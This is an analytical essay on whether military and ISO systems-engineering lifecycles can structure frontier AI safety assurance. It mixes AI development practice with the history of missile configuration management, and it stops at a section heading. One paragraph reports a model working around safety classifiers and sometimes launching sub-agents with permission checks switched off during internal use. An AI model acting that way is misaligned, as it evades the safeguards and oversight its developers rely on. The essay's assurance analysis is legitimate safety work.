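# Whether the systems-engineering lifecycle of MIL-STD-499 and ISO 15288 can structure the assurance of frontier AI development

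## The question, the basic terms and how a frontier model is developed

Systems engineering is the discipline of planning, building and checking large systems, such as aircraft, satellites and power stations, so that the parts work together and the whole does what its buyers wanted. Two standards describe how to practise it over a system's whole life. MIL-STD-499 is an American military standard from 1969. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, usually shortened to ISO 15288, is an international standard first published in 2002. Its current edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023).

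The question is whether the systems-engineering lifecycle in MIL-STD-499 and ISO 15288 can structure the assurance of frontier AI development. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 or OpenAI's Astra. Assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, here mainly safety.

A lifecycle can "structure" assurance in three senses. It can organise records and responsibilities by setting out which documents exist, who writes them and who answers for each decision. It can fix decision points, where work stops until someone has reviewed the evidence and agreed to continue. Or it can give good reason to believe that a model is safe. These tend to occur together in a well-run aircraft programme, so they are easy to confuse. But a firm can file every test report, hold every review on schedule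 and still ship an autopilot that fails in icing conditions because nobody thought to test it there. Likewise, a lifecycle could organise the records of frontier AI development without giving good reason to believe that the model is safe.

### The terms, on an autopilot

Suppose an aircraft maker hires an electronics firm to build an autopilot that must hold altitude. The aircraft maker is the *acquirer*, the party that obtains the system, and the electronics firm is the *supplier*, the party that builds it. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow the two to belong to one organisation, as they usually do at an AI developer, whose own staff are the first users of its models.

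A *requirement* is a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. For example, pilots need the aircraft to stay at the altitude they have selected. A requirement for this, with made-up figures, might be "The autopilot shall keep the aircraft within 100 feet of the selected altitude, between 5,000 and 40,000 feet, in turbulence up to moderate." Without the conditions, a tester would not know how much turbulence the autopilot must handle.

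The supplier writes the autopilot's control software and installs it in a box with sensors. Together they form a *configuration item*, meaning a piece of hardware or software, or a set of them, whose versions and changes the project controls as one unit. Once the firm formally approves and freezes version 3, that version becomes a *baseline*, and engineers can change it only through an approved procedure. Otherwise someone could change the software after a test, and the test report would no longer describe the current autopilot.

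*Verification* is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. The engineers load version 3 into a simulator, feed in gusts and measure the altitude. It never strays more than 80 feet, so it passes. *Validation* is checking that the system serves its intended use in its real setting, so airline crews now fly with version 3 on ordinary routes. It holds altitude by pitching the nose up and down so briskly that passengers are sick, and the crews switch it off. Version 3 still passes every verification test because the requirement leaves out comfort. The firm could have caught this omission earlier through *requirements validation*, which is checking that the requirements are the right ones, for example by showing the draft to pilots before anyone wrote code.

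Before the first flight, the two firms hold a *technical review*, a formal examination of evidence against set criteria before work proceeds. The review is a *gate* only if failing it keeps the aircraft on the ground.

In a *safety case*, a developer argues step by step from evidence that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. (An *assurance case* is the general form, which can address any property.) The supplier might argue that the autopilot is safe in an airliner with two pilots because a sensor failure sets off an alarm and the crew then has time to take over, and cite simulator runs for both claims. That argument would not hold for the same software in an aircraft with nobody on board. *Tailoring* is selecting, changing or omitting parts of a standard to suit a project, and recording why. A maker of autopilots for small survey drones might omit the trial with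 airline crews and record the reason.

The *system life cycle* is the evolution of a system from conception to retirement, which engineers often divide into *stages* such as development, production and use. A *process* is a set of related activities that turns inputs into outputs, such as verification. The same process can run in several stages. Engineers can verify an autopilot while they develop it, again after each software change, and again years later when they replace a sensor. ISO 15288 prescribes no particular life cycle model or development method, lets users apply the processes repeatedly and at the same time, and notes that stages often overlap. The objection that AI development is iterative while systems engineering is linear therefore does not apply to ISO 15288.

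### From data to release, and round again

Development starts with data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, lists the training sources as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the rest. In *pretraining*, a developer uses such data to adjust the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well.

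*Post-training* turns this predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic uses this step to train its Claude models towards the values in its constitution, a document on how they should behave. An engineer codes the autopilot's response to a gust directly, whereas a post-training team chooses what to reward and then has to find out how the resulting model behaves. The recipe seems stable at this level of description. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in its account of training.

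During training, developers save and test copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, then judges the risk from the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Some versions exist mainly for testing or research. A "helpful-only" version lacks the usual safeguards, so refusals do not hide what the model can do. Several of the biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier snapshot of this kind. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside evaluators tested various versions of the model.

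Many of these tests check whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. It treats Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold but judged that it falls short of the higher one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

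*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places it between research, where the company confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and external deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers (programs that detect and block risky exchanges) and, very occasionally, launching subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

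A released model includes safeguards as well as weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. Development also continues after release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade ten weeks after the 5.1 system card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment both during development and after deployment, drawing on post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents.

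Several of these steps repeat or overlap. Post-training and evaluation alternate, because the team changes the training after a bad result. Internal deployment overlaps with testing. Anthropic's engineers, for example, were already using the 5.2 models on large software migrations during prerelease testing. Failures in internal use lead to new tests, as in OpenAI's case. Evaluation runs through every stage, so in ISO 15288's terms it is a process rather than a stage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed test suites, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

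Earlier models also help to build later ones by generating training data, writing code and running experiments for researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examines how much this speeds up the work in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarises the figures in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

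Anthropic also assesses the speed. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of the company's progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz disputes the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate.

In ISO 15288, an *enabling system* supports the system of interest during its life cycle without necessarily contributing to its function in operation, and it has a life cycle of its own. The flight simulator is an enabling system for the autopilot. An older Claude model that writes training data for a newer one also fits the definition. Unlike a faulty simulator, which might let a bad autopilot through, a faulty model could pass some of its own bad behavior on to its successor through the data.

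### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have argued for using either standard on frontier development as a whole. A first search found no published work that does so, and neither did three further queries on ISO 15288 in early December 2026, one of the web and two of a preprint archive. The search was limited, so such work may exist. In related work, ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) adapts the processes of ISO 15288 to AI systems in general. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) organises the building of agents by lifecycle activity, from requirements to maintenance, but these agents are software built around a language model, and training the model itself is a separate task. *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models* (2024) surveys uses of systems engineering with language models and reports that some earlier writers want more systems engineering in AI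 projects, while others think the approach itself has to change first.

The argument therefore has to be a reconstruction, worked out from what the lifecycle needs in order to do for a frontier model what it does for an autopilot. It has four premises:

1. The developer can state in advance what the system must and must not do.
2. The developer can hold the thing under assessment fixed, or control its changes.
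3. Reviews fall before the danger arises, and someone can refuse to proceed.
4. Tests can show that the system meets the requirements.

If all four hold, a review board has good reason to let the work continue when it sees good test results for a frozen version, measured against the right requirements, before anyone is at risk. All four hold well enough for the autopilot, but each holds somewhat less well for a frontier model.

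Requirements are easier to state in advance for a machine with one job. ISO/IEC/IEEE define safety as the expectation that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", and an engineer can list those conditions for the autopilot. With a general-purpose model, users can create whatever conditions they think up. Capability thresholds fill part of the gap, but they specify when a developer must have stronger safeguards, not what the model must never do. They can also be vague. Anthropic sets cutoffs for individual tests, such as counting a score above 0.80 on its two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But Anthropic judges all the evidence together to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the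 higher biological threshold.

The premise that the model stays fixed is reasonable for a saved file of weights, which does not wear out or drift. But people use the weights together with classifiers, access rules and tools, any of which can change while the weights stay the same. If a score comes from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, someone also has to argue that it applies to the version on sale.

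An autopilot endangers nobody until the aircraft flies, so a review before first flight is early enough. A model can act on real computers while its developer is still training or testing it, so a review just before public release may come too late. OpenAI now takes this view of its own work, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. An early review must also include someone with the power to stop the run.

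The premise about tests may be the hardest to meet. Altitude is a single number governed by well-understood physics, so an autopilot that holds altitude in a weak gust and a strong one will usually hold it in a gust in between. Nobody has a comparable theory to predict what a language model will do on a prompt that falls between two tested ones, or on a task that runs for days instead of minutes. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model, for example, were discovered only when it was in use.

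The three senses of "structure" depend on these premises to different degrees. Keeping records and responsibilities in order takes little more than control over versions and changes. Decision points depend on timing and the power to refuse. They can be useful even where the tests are poor, because a board may stop work if the evidence is too weak. Good reason to believe that a model is safe requires all four premises, unless a developer can justify that belief another way.

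## How the standards arose, were withdrawn and returned

The systems-engineering lifecycle grew out of the US Air Force's effort in the 1950s to build working long-range missiles. Engineers developed configuration management to keep a missile's drawings matched to the missile itself, and officials later added phased reviews, mainly to control spending. Both practices primarily affect records and decision points, and there is less evidence on whether they make a system safer or more reliable. Some of that evidence comes from something close to an experiment, because the Pentagon cancelled many of its military standards after 1994 and later brought some back.

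### Missiles and the need for an integrator

Before the missile programme, the Air Force developed aircraft in sequence. A manufacturer delivered a prototype, engineers at Wright Field in Ohio added guns and electronics, and pilots flew it and reported faults. The factory built aircraft in large numbers only after these steps. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002), an official history, explains why this sequence failed for missiles. A missile has no crew to report faults, and each test flight destroys it, so even a test programme needs a production line.

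Missiles also had faults that no single branch of engineering could fix. Rocket engines shook the whole vehicle over a wide range of frequencies, which broke joints and electrical connections far from the engine. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* calls vibration one of the first "system issues", because neither a structural engineer nor a propulsion expert could solve it alone.

In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann urged the government to develop intercontinental missiles as fast as the technology allowed. The Air Force gave the job to a new organisation near Los Angeles, led by General Bernard Schriever. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964), the technology was within reach by then, but nobody in the military or in industry could manage such a programme.

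Schriever hired a young company, Ramo-Wooldridge, as systems integrator. Convair built the Atlas missile, while Ramo-Wooldridge wrote specifications, checked the contractors' work and settled conflicts between the parts. As integrator, it could find design changes that a team responsible only for engines would have missed. Early on, its engineers worked with outside scientists and found that a blunter nose cone would weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. The lighter nose cone cut the weight of the whole vehicle from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds and the number of engines from five to three.

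The other contractors disliked the arrangement, since Ramo-Wooldridge saw their work and might later compete with them. The Air Force barred the company from making hardware for any missile programme on which it advised. In 1960 the non-profit Aerospace Corporation took over part of the company's role. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's general counsel saw these steps as separating technical judgement first from manufacturing and then from profit. Frontier AI developers keep technical judgement less separate, since the people who judge whether a model is ready mostly work for the company that sells it.

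### Concurrency and its failures

Schriever's method was *concurrency*, which meant working on design, factory tooling, launch sites and crew training at the same time, rather than in sequence as engineers usually had. He also started a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed. To speed up decisions, he and his allies challenged the approval process, which required 38 separate approvals or concurrences for a missile test facility. From November 1955, a single committee in the Office of the Secretary of Defense reviewed one plan for the whole programme each year.

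The weakness of concurrency was that engineers who altered one component might also have to alter missiles already built, the tooling that made them and the bases that would receive them. Many changes also went unrecorded in the contracts. Johnson describes how Ramo-Wooldridge staff preferred to persuade contractors in meetings instead of issuing formal directives, so the official record increasingly differed from the actual designs. The Air Force discovered the mismatch when it negotiated the contracts and found large cost overruns.

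The first two Atlas missile tests, in mid-1957, ended in engine failure, and the first series produced three successes and five failures. Atlas D, the first version in operational form, had a 68% success rate. Johnson attributes four of the 13 Atlas D failures to mistakes by personnel, five to random part failures, two to engine problems and only two to design flaws, so even a perfect review of the drawings would not have prevented most of them.

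Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers had estimated that for a missile to have a 50% chance of success in war, it should succeed in 90% of flights under ideal test conditions, so each subsystem could fail only 2 to 3% of the time. For example, if a missile has four subsystems that fail independently, and each works 97.5% of the time, all four work in about 90% of flights (0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90). A few flights cannot establish a failure rate that low. To be 95% confident that a subsystem fails no more than 2.5% of the time, a tester would need about 119 consecutive flights without a failure of that subsystem.

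The engineers therefore moved most of the testing to the ground. They stressed components until they broke, fired engines with the missile tied down, and began flight tests with little more than an airframe, an engine and an autopilot, adding subsystems after each success. AI developers have an advantage because they can run a saved model thousands of times without destroying it. But like the missile engineers, they must also work out whether test conditions resemble conditions in use.

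Outsiders also had trouble judging the missiles' reliability. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80% reliable. In April 1960 Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, called that figure "optimistically inaccurate" and said the true figure was 56%. In October the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, complained that in a year of owning Atlas it had "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target, though the command preferred bombers and so was not a neutral judge. An Atlas and a Titan also blew up on the ground that year and destroyed their test facilities. An Air Force board blamed inadequate testing and training, and weak control of quality and configuration.

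### Configuration control

Some failures occurred simply because the missile on the launch pad did not match its drawings. In the rush to fix problems, people from the launch teams, the contractors or the Air Force had modified missiles without recording the changes. Engineers investigating a failure could then be studying a design that had never flown.

The remedy was *configuration control*. The Air Force introduced it on the Minuteman missile in the autumn of 1959, drawing on Boeing's practice with aircraft, and soon extended it to Atlas and other projects. Anyone who wanted a change had to take it to a board with members from every affected group. Suppose an engineer wanted to raise the voltage of the power supply from 5 volts to 7. Every component that drew power might have to change too, so the board made sure that the people responsible for those components heard about the change before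 it was made. Once the board approved a change, the paperwork linked the new specification to the new drawings, the hardware and the test procedures.

Managers soon realized that the board could also control the budget if it rejected any proposal without an estimate of cost and delay. Colonel Samuel Phillips, who ran Minuteman, promoted this wider version, called *configuration management*. It also had contractual force, because the government paid for changes the board approved and the contractor paid for the rest.

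A related procedure, System Requirements Analysis, traced each detailed requirement back to a general one. The top requirement might be to deliver a one-megaton warhead over 5,000 miles to within one mile of the target. Engineers broke this down into requirements, often thousands, for parts and procedures, so that each part had a stated reason to exist.

Minuteman came in on budget and on schedule, and from the mid-1960s more than 90% of satellite launches on Atlas, Titan and Thor-Delta rockets succeeded. Johnson gives much of the credit to the new management methods. He also points out that Minuteman burned solid fuel, which eliminated the leaks, pumps and turbines that had caused so much trouble. Engineers also had years of launcher failures to learn from. The record is therefore consistent with the claim that configuration management improved reliability, but it cannot show by how much.

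### Phased planning

The Air Force wrote Schriever's methods into its "375-series" of regulations, the first of which appeared in August 1960. The regulations gave project officers wide authority and divided a programme into conception, acquisition and operation. Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis, who helped to write them, concluded in 1962 that concurrency needs "MORE formality, not LESS". This applies fairly directly to frontier AI, where developers also build the product, its safeguards and its tests at the same time. The pace of the work is a reason to control changes more strictly, since a loose record goes out of date sooner.

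When Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford, became Secretary of Defense in 1961, a contract for preliminary design more or less committed the government to the rest of the project. McNamara wanted a different approach, and his deputy director of research and engineering, John Rubel, proposed *phased planning*. A contractor would first produce a preliminary design with drawings, specifications, a schedule and a cost estimate. The Secretary could approve the project and release money for full development only after a review of that work.

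Cost figures supported Rubel's case. A study by the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-backed research institute, found that six missile projects had overrun their budgets by more than a factor of four and their schedules by more than 50%. Non-missile projects overran their costs by at least 70% on average. Rubel argued that defining projects clearly would make them easier to cancel, and that better focus would speed up the ones that survived.

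Air Force officers objected that McNamara was asking for certainty too soon. Colonel Jewell Maxwell complained that the new phase demanded final definitions when the data were "most meager", and reported an estimate that it would add six to nine months to one missile programme. Colonel Otto Glasser feared that a proposal that had to get through a long series of boards would end up using only technology nobody objected to. *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) later criticised McNamara's rule as a demand for "perfection on paper" before contract work could start.

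The disagreement was about how much engineers can learn from analysis before they build anything. The overruns show that concurrency was expensive, but not that phased planning would have cost less for the same missiles. Not everyone agreed that concurrency had failed. Air Force / Space Digest (1964) called its success probably the programme's foremost accomplishment and credited new procedures for handling design changes. Both sides kept configuration control. In 1965 the Department of Defense made phased planning central to its development rules.

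McNamara's gate came before the large spending, which for a frontier model would mean before the main training run. A review at that point would be early enough to prevent most of the danger, but the reviewers would have no finished model to test, so Maxwell's objection would apply to them with some force.

An argument from 1960 is even closer to the case of AI. Schriever had asked for a study of the Air Force's electronic systems, hoping it would support his methods. These were mostly command-and-control systems, in which computers help officers track threats and direct forces. The *Winter Study*, organised by John Jacobs of the research organisation MITRE, concluded instead that because such a system automates the way an organisation works, the military had to settle its strategy and procedures first, and engineers should experiment alongside the operators before committing to hardware.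 Experience with SAGE, the computerised air-defence network, had already shown that people's understanding of what the computer should do changed as they used it. Schriever's headquarters demanded a sanitised version, which came out almost nine months after the original.

Configuration management met much less resistance. When an air-defence project adopted it in 1962, MITRE and the Air Force's electronics division had to invent software equivalents for hardware baselines. According to Johnson, they did so without controversy because they had worked much the same way since a software crisis on SAGE in the mid-1950s. Even then, controlling versions carried over to software more easily than planning everything in advance.

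### Apollo and MIL-STD-499

People who had used the practices brought them to the Moon programme. George Mueller took charge of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight in September 1963 and brought in Phillips from Minuteman to direct Apollo. Phillips asked Schriever for more Air Force officers. According to a history from Edwards AFB, his list of 55 posts, mostly in project control and configuration management, became known as "Project 55". In May 1964 Phillips issued a configuration management manual, which *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes as patterned after Air Force procedures. A later edition, NASA's *Apollo Program Configuration Management Manual*, told users to consider the cost and complexity of the work when applying it, an early form of tailoring.

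Apollo's success greatly improved the reputation of systems engineering, though the method's contribution is hard to separate from the programme's other advantages, including an enormous budget. In a report on the Saturn rockets, NASA (1974) attributed their successful management to combining the decades of experience in Wernher von Braun's rocket team with methods from the armed services and industry. Von Braun asked for "a little more flexibility" than the new system allowed.

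Apollo was also under configuration management when a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967. Lichtgarn notes in a review of *The Secret of Apollo* that the investigators found no flaw in the basic organisation of management. The fire spread through a cabin filled with pure oxygen and flammable material. A complete record of the configuration would have listed both, but someone would still have had to recognise the combination as a hazard.

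European rocketry is a rough comparison. The European Launcher Development Organisation adopted the American methods only haphazardly, and its rocket failed repeatedly at the interfaces between stages built by different countries. Its successor, the European Space Agency, borrowed much more from NASA and did well. But the first organisation also had no power to award contracts or direct the engineering, so its weak authority may explain the failures just as well as its weak methods do. Weak authority and weak methods usually go together, since a change board can do little if its members may ignore it.

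Meanwhile the Air Force turned its experience into manuals. Air Force Systems Command's *AFSCM 375-5* (1966) set out a single process for designing any system, with a "road map" of engineering actions and forms for recording requirements and trade-offs. In the foreword, Schriever warned that no programme would need every provision in the manuals and told directors to use them selectively. The manual advised managers to write its requirements into each contract's statement of work in enough detail to make them enforceable.

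MIL-STD-499, catalogued as *MIL STD- System Engineering Management*, followed in 1969. It gave contractors criteria for their proposed engineering management plans, and gave officials the same criteria for their side of the work. The 1974 revision, *MIL STD- Engineering Management*, required a contractor to submit this plan as a separate and complete part of its bid, naming who had responsibility and authority for the engineering. Companies now had to promise a lifecycle to win work, and the buyer could enforce it.

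A second layer of review was added in the same year. *DoD's 5000 Documents*, a history of acquisition policy, records that Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard set up a council in May 1969 to review major programmes at their milestones. The council's senior officials advised on whether a programme should continue. At a lower level, engineers held technical reviews to judge whether the design was ready. A guide from the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division (ESD) tied those technical reviews to MIL-STD-499 and the 375-series. The two layers are easy to confuse, and later reforms have mostly aimed at the upper one.

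### Withdrawal and return

By the late 1980s engineers wanted to replace MIL-STD-499A. Aeronautical Systems Center's *Systems Engineering Guide* (1996) says that a draft of 499B went through years of review by the armed services and industry before reaching the Pentagon for approval in October 1993. It was never approved. In June 1994 Secretary of Defense William Perry told the department to rely on commercial standards and performance specifications, and to use most military standards only with a waiver. He wanted to cut costs and open defence work to ordinary commercial firms. The *Systems Engineering Guide*, which drew on the draft, describes "a critical shortfall" in the definition of systems engineering.

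Industry bodies filled part of the gap. The textbook *Managing Complex Technical Projects* notes that people regard one interim standard, EIA/IS 632, as 499B without the military content. The engineering society IEEE produced another, IEEE 1220. Work on an international standard also started in 1994.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Air Force issues MIL-STD-499 |
| May 1974 | MIL-STD-499A replaces it |
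| 1991–1994 | Drafts of MIL-STD-499B circulate, but the Pentagon never issues it |
| June 1994 | Perry's memorandum restricts the use of military standards |
| From 1994 | EIA/IS 632 and IEEE 1220 serve as interim industry standards |
| November 2002 | First edition of ISO/IEC 15288 |
| 2004 | IEEE adopts ISO/IEC 15288 |
| 2008, 2015, 2023 | Revised editions of 15288 |
| 2014 | Date carried by IEEE 15288.1 and 15288.2, the defence supplements |
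| 2015 | IEEE publishes the supplements and the Department of Defense adopts them |
| February 2026 | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7:2026 replaces the 2019 edition on defence programmes |

MIL-STD-499 set out what a contractor had to plan and submit for a particular buyer, whereas ISO 15288 describes a general set of processes for organisations of any size and almost any kind of system. *Transition to the Systems Engineering Standards for Defense Programs* (Roedler and Davis, 2015) describes ISO 15288 as focusing on "what" and leaving the "how" to its users.

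This generality caused problems for buyers. Defense Standardization Program Journal's *Non-Government Standards* (2015) gives the example of EIA-649, the commercial standard that replaced the military one for configuration management. According to its foreword, EIA-649 is not a requirements document as such, and defence contracts applied it inconsistently. In 2011 the department let the armed services make a case for reinstating some of the cancelled standards. Working with industry through IEEE, the services produced 15288.1, which adapts the general processes to defence contracts and specifies outputs, and 15288.2, which sets criteria for technical reviews.

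The 2026 ISO/IEC/IEEE defence standard gives the same reason, that 15288 lacks the defence-specific requirements that make a contract between acquirer and supplier work well. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, can adopt ISO 15288 now because it needs no outside buyer, but that also means nobody outside the company can hold them to it. The government could enforce MIL-STD-499 by refusing to award a contract or to pay. Holding an AI developer to the lifecycle would therefore require a substitute for the government as customer.

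### Whether the discipline improves results

The best-known survey is *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (2012), by Joseph Elm and Dennis Goldenson of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They collected answers from 148 projects, mostly in defence. Respondents described their project's systems-engineering work, such as its plans, requirements and reviews, and how well the project had met its budget, schedule and technical goals. The top group for performance included 15% of the projects with the least systems engineering, 24% of those in the middle group and 57% of those with the most.

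The study measured the relationship with a statistic called gamma. Among pairs of projects that differ in both systems engineering and performance, gamma is the share in which the project with more systems engineering did better, minus the share in which it did worse. The overall value was 0.49, which means that the project with more systems engineering did better in roughly three out of four such pairs. Gamma was 0.62 for the more challenging projects and 0.34 for the less challenging ones.

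The association is strong, but it does not show that systems engineering caused the better results. A capable company with a sensible customer may both do good systems engineering and deliver on time. A project in trouble may drop its reviews to save money, in which case the trouble came first. The same people reported both the practices and the results, and someone whose project went well may remember its planning as better than it was.

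For his doctoral thesis, *Systems Engineering Return on Investment* (2013), Eric Honour interviewed people from about 50 programmes and compared the share of cost spent on systems engineering with how each programme turned out. He estimated that the best share for a typical programme was about 14% of total cost. He also estimated that an extra dollar would save as much as seven dollars in a programme that did almost no systems engineering, and about three and a half in one at the median level. These savings estimates assume that a programme that spent more would move along the curve he fitted to other programmes, which a correlation doesn't guarantee.

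Honour's more important finding for assurance is that systems-engineering effort correlated with better results on cost and schedule, but not with the technical quality of the finished system. This may be because teams hold quality fixed and let cost and schedule slip until they reach it. Even so, the finding gives little support for the idea that more systems engineering will by itself make a model safer, and neither study counted accidents.

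Military space programmes had serious problems in the years after 1994. Between August 1998 and April 1999 three Titan IV launches in a row failed. The third left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a constant in the upper stage's flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, and none of the later checks caught it. Large satellite programmes, such as the missile-warning system SBIRS High, were also running far over budget.

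In 2003 a Pentagon panel under Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta, examined the state of military space programmes. It concluded that cost had replaced mission success as managers' main concern, that the government had lost much of its ability to lead such programmes, and that some companies had failed to follow proven practices. At about that time, the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center began putting standards back into its contracts. Roedler and Davis reported that its list of compulsory standards had 69 documents by 2015. The reason they gave was that nobody can test-fly a satellite or send a repair crew to it.

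The Defense Standardization Program Journal reports a similar pattern in manufacturing. After the department cancelled its manufacturing standard, contracts mostly omitted the subject, and companies cut work that no customer had demanded. One industry leader reported laying off every engineer whose job was to make designs easier to produce. According to the journal, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced cost overruns, delays and quality problems to immature manufacturing.

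The withdrawal probably did some damage, particularly where people followed a practice only because a contract required it, but how much is uncertain. In the 1990s the Pentagon was also cutting its budget and engineering staff, and giving contractors more responsibility for whole programmes. Any of these changes could have produced the failures that the Young panel described. The office that manages defence standards also publishes the journal, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

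### The case for shorter cycles

GAO's later work instead supports iterative development. *Leading Practices: Iterative Cycles Enable Rapid Delivery of Complex, Innovative Products* (2023) found that successful companies build a basic version of a complex product, test it with users and revise the design in repeated cycles, whereas weapons programmes tend to fix their requirements years in advance. In 2025 GAO reported that major weapons programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability. The comparison has the same weakness as the surveys, because GAO picked companies that had succeeded and so left out any that iterated and failed.

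For software, the case against long phases is stronger. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, argued in *Software Is Never Done* (2019) that the department should stop buying software as if it were hardware, with a development phase that comes to an end. In 2020 the department created a separate acquisition route for software, on which programmes must deliver working capability at least once a year. These reforms repeat much of the *Winter Study*'s advice from 60 years earlier. They also suit frontier models, which developers update every few months. Yearly or monthly releases still need version control and tests, though, so the reforms are mainly an argument against early fixed requirements and infrequent approvals.

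The reforms of 2025 went further. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software route the preferred one for software development. In April an executive order directed the department to favour commercial products and faster forms of contract, and to consider cancelling major programmes that were well behind schedule or over budget. In August the department began to abolish the joint process through which the armed services had agreed their requirements. In November Hegseth announced a wider overhaul that gave executives in charge of whole portfolios more power to trade performance against speed and fewer approvals to obtain.

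These changes mainly affect the upper layer of review, which Packard's council began, and the setting of requirements. They affect the engineering reviews underneath much less. A new edition of the defence version of ISO 15288 came out in February 2026, three months after Hegseth's announcement, and ISO/IEC/IEEE still list the US Department of Defense among the agencies it is for.

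## What MIL-STD-499 and ISO 15288 require

MIL-STD-499 requires a contractor to write an engineering plan and to keep comparing the design with its targets. ISO 15288 describes thirty processes and lets each organisation choose which ones to adopt. A separate military standard, MIL-STD-1521, and its successors set out the sequence of design reviews that many people associate with MIL-STD-499 and ISO 15288.

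### The plan in MIL-STD-499A

The US Air Force's *Engineering Management* (1974), better known as MIL-STD-499A, listed task statements from which programme managers could pick those that suited a contract. Managers also decided whether to apply the standard at all. If they did, each bidder had to submit a three-part System Engineering Management Plan.

Part I covers planning and control. The contractor states who has responsibility and authority for the systems engineering, including subcontractors' work. It describes how it will control requirements and documents, and it schedules the technical reviews.

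Part II describes the engineering process, which turns the customer's need into specifications. The contractor explains how it will run trade studies, which compare design options such as a larger battery and a larger solar panel. It also lists the kinds of mathematical models and simulations it will use, and explains how it has tailored the process to the project.

Part III deals with engineering specialties. The 1969 version, *System Engineering Management*, named safety, reliability, ease of maintenance, human factors and resistance to electromagnetic interference, among others. Specialists often want incompatible things. For example, a safety engineer may want a second valve in a satellite's fuel line so that one leaking valve can't fire a thruster. A reliability engineer may object that the thruster will now fail if either valve sticks shut. Under MIL-STD-499A, the contractor has to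 show how it will consider each specialty in every iteration of the design. Where two specialties overlap, it also has to define who is responsible for what.

The stated aim of Part III is the "best mix" of the performance values in the contract. Engineers may therefore trade safety against other qualities unless the customer writes a firm limit into the contract. A frontier AI developer has no such customer, so if it wrote a plan of this kind, it would have to set the limit itself and keep to it when a competitor released a better model.

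A management plan of this sort mainly organises records and responsibilities, and a frontier developer could write one fairly easily. Part III might be the most useful part, because biology, cybersecurity and alignment specialists and sales staff all make demands on the same model. But the plan contains only commitments about how people will work, so it provides no evidence about the system they will build.

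The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-499A NOTICE-2* (2017) offers the defence version of ISO 15288 as a replacement for the cancelled standard.

### Technical performance measurement

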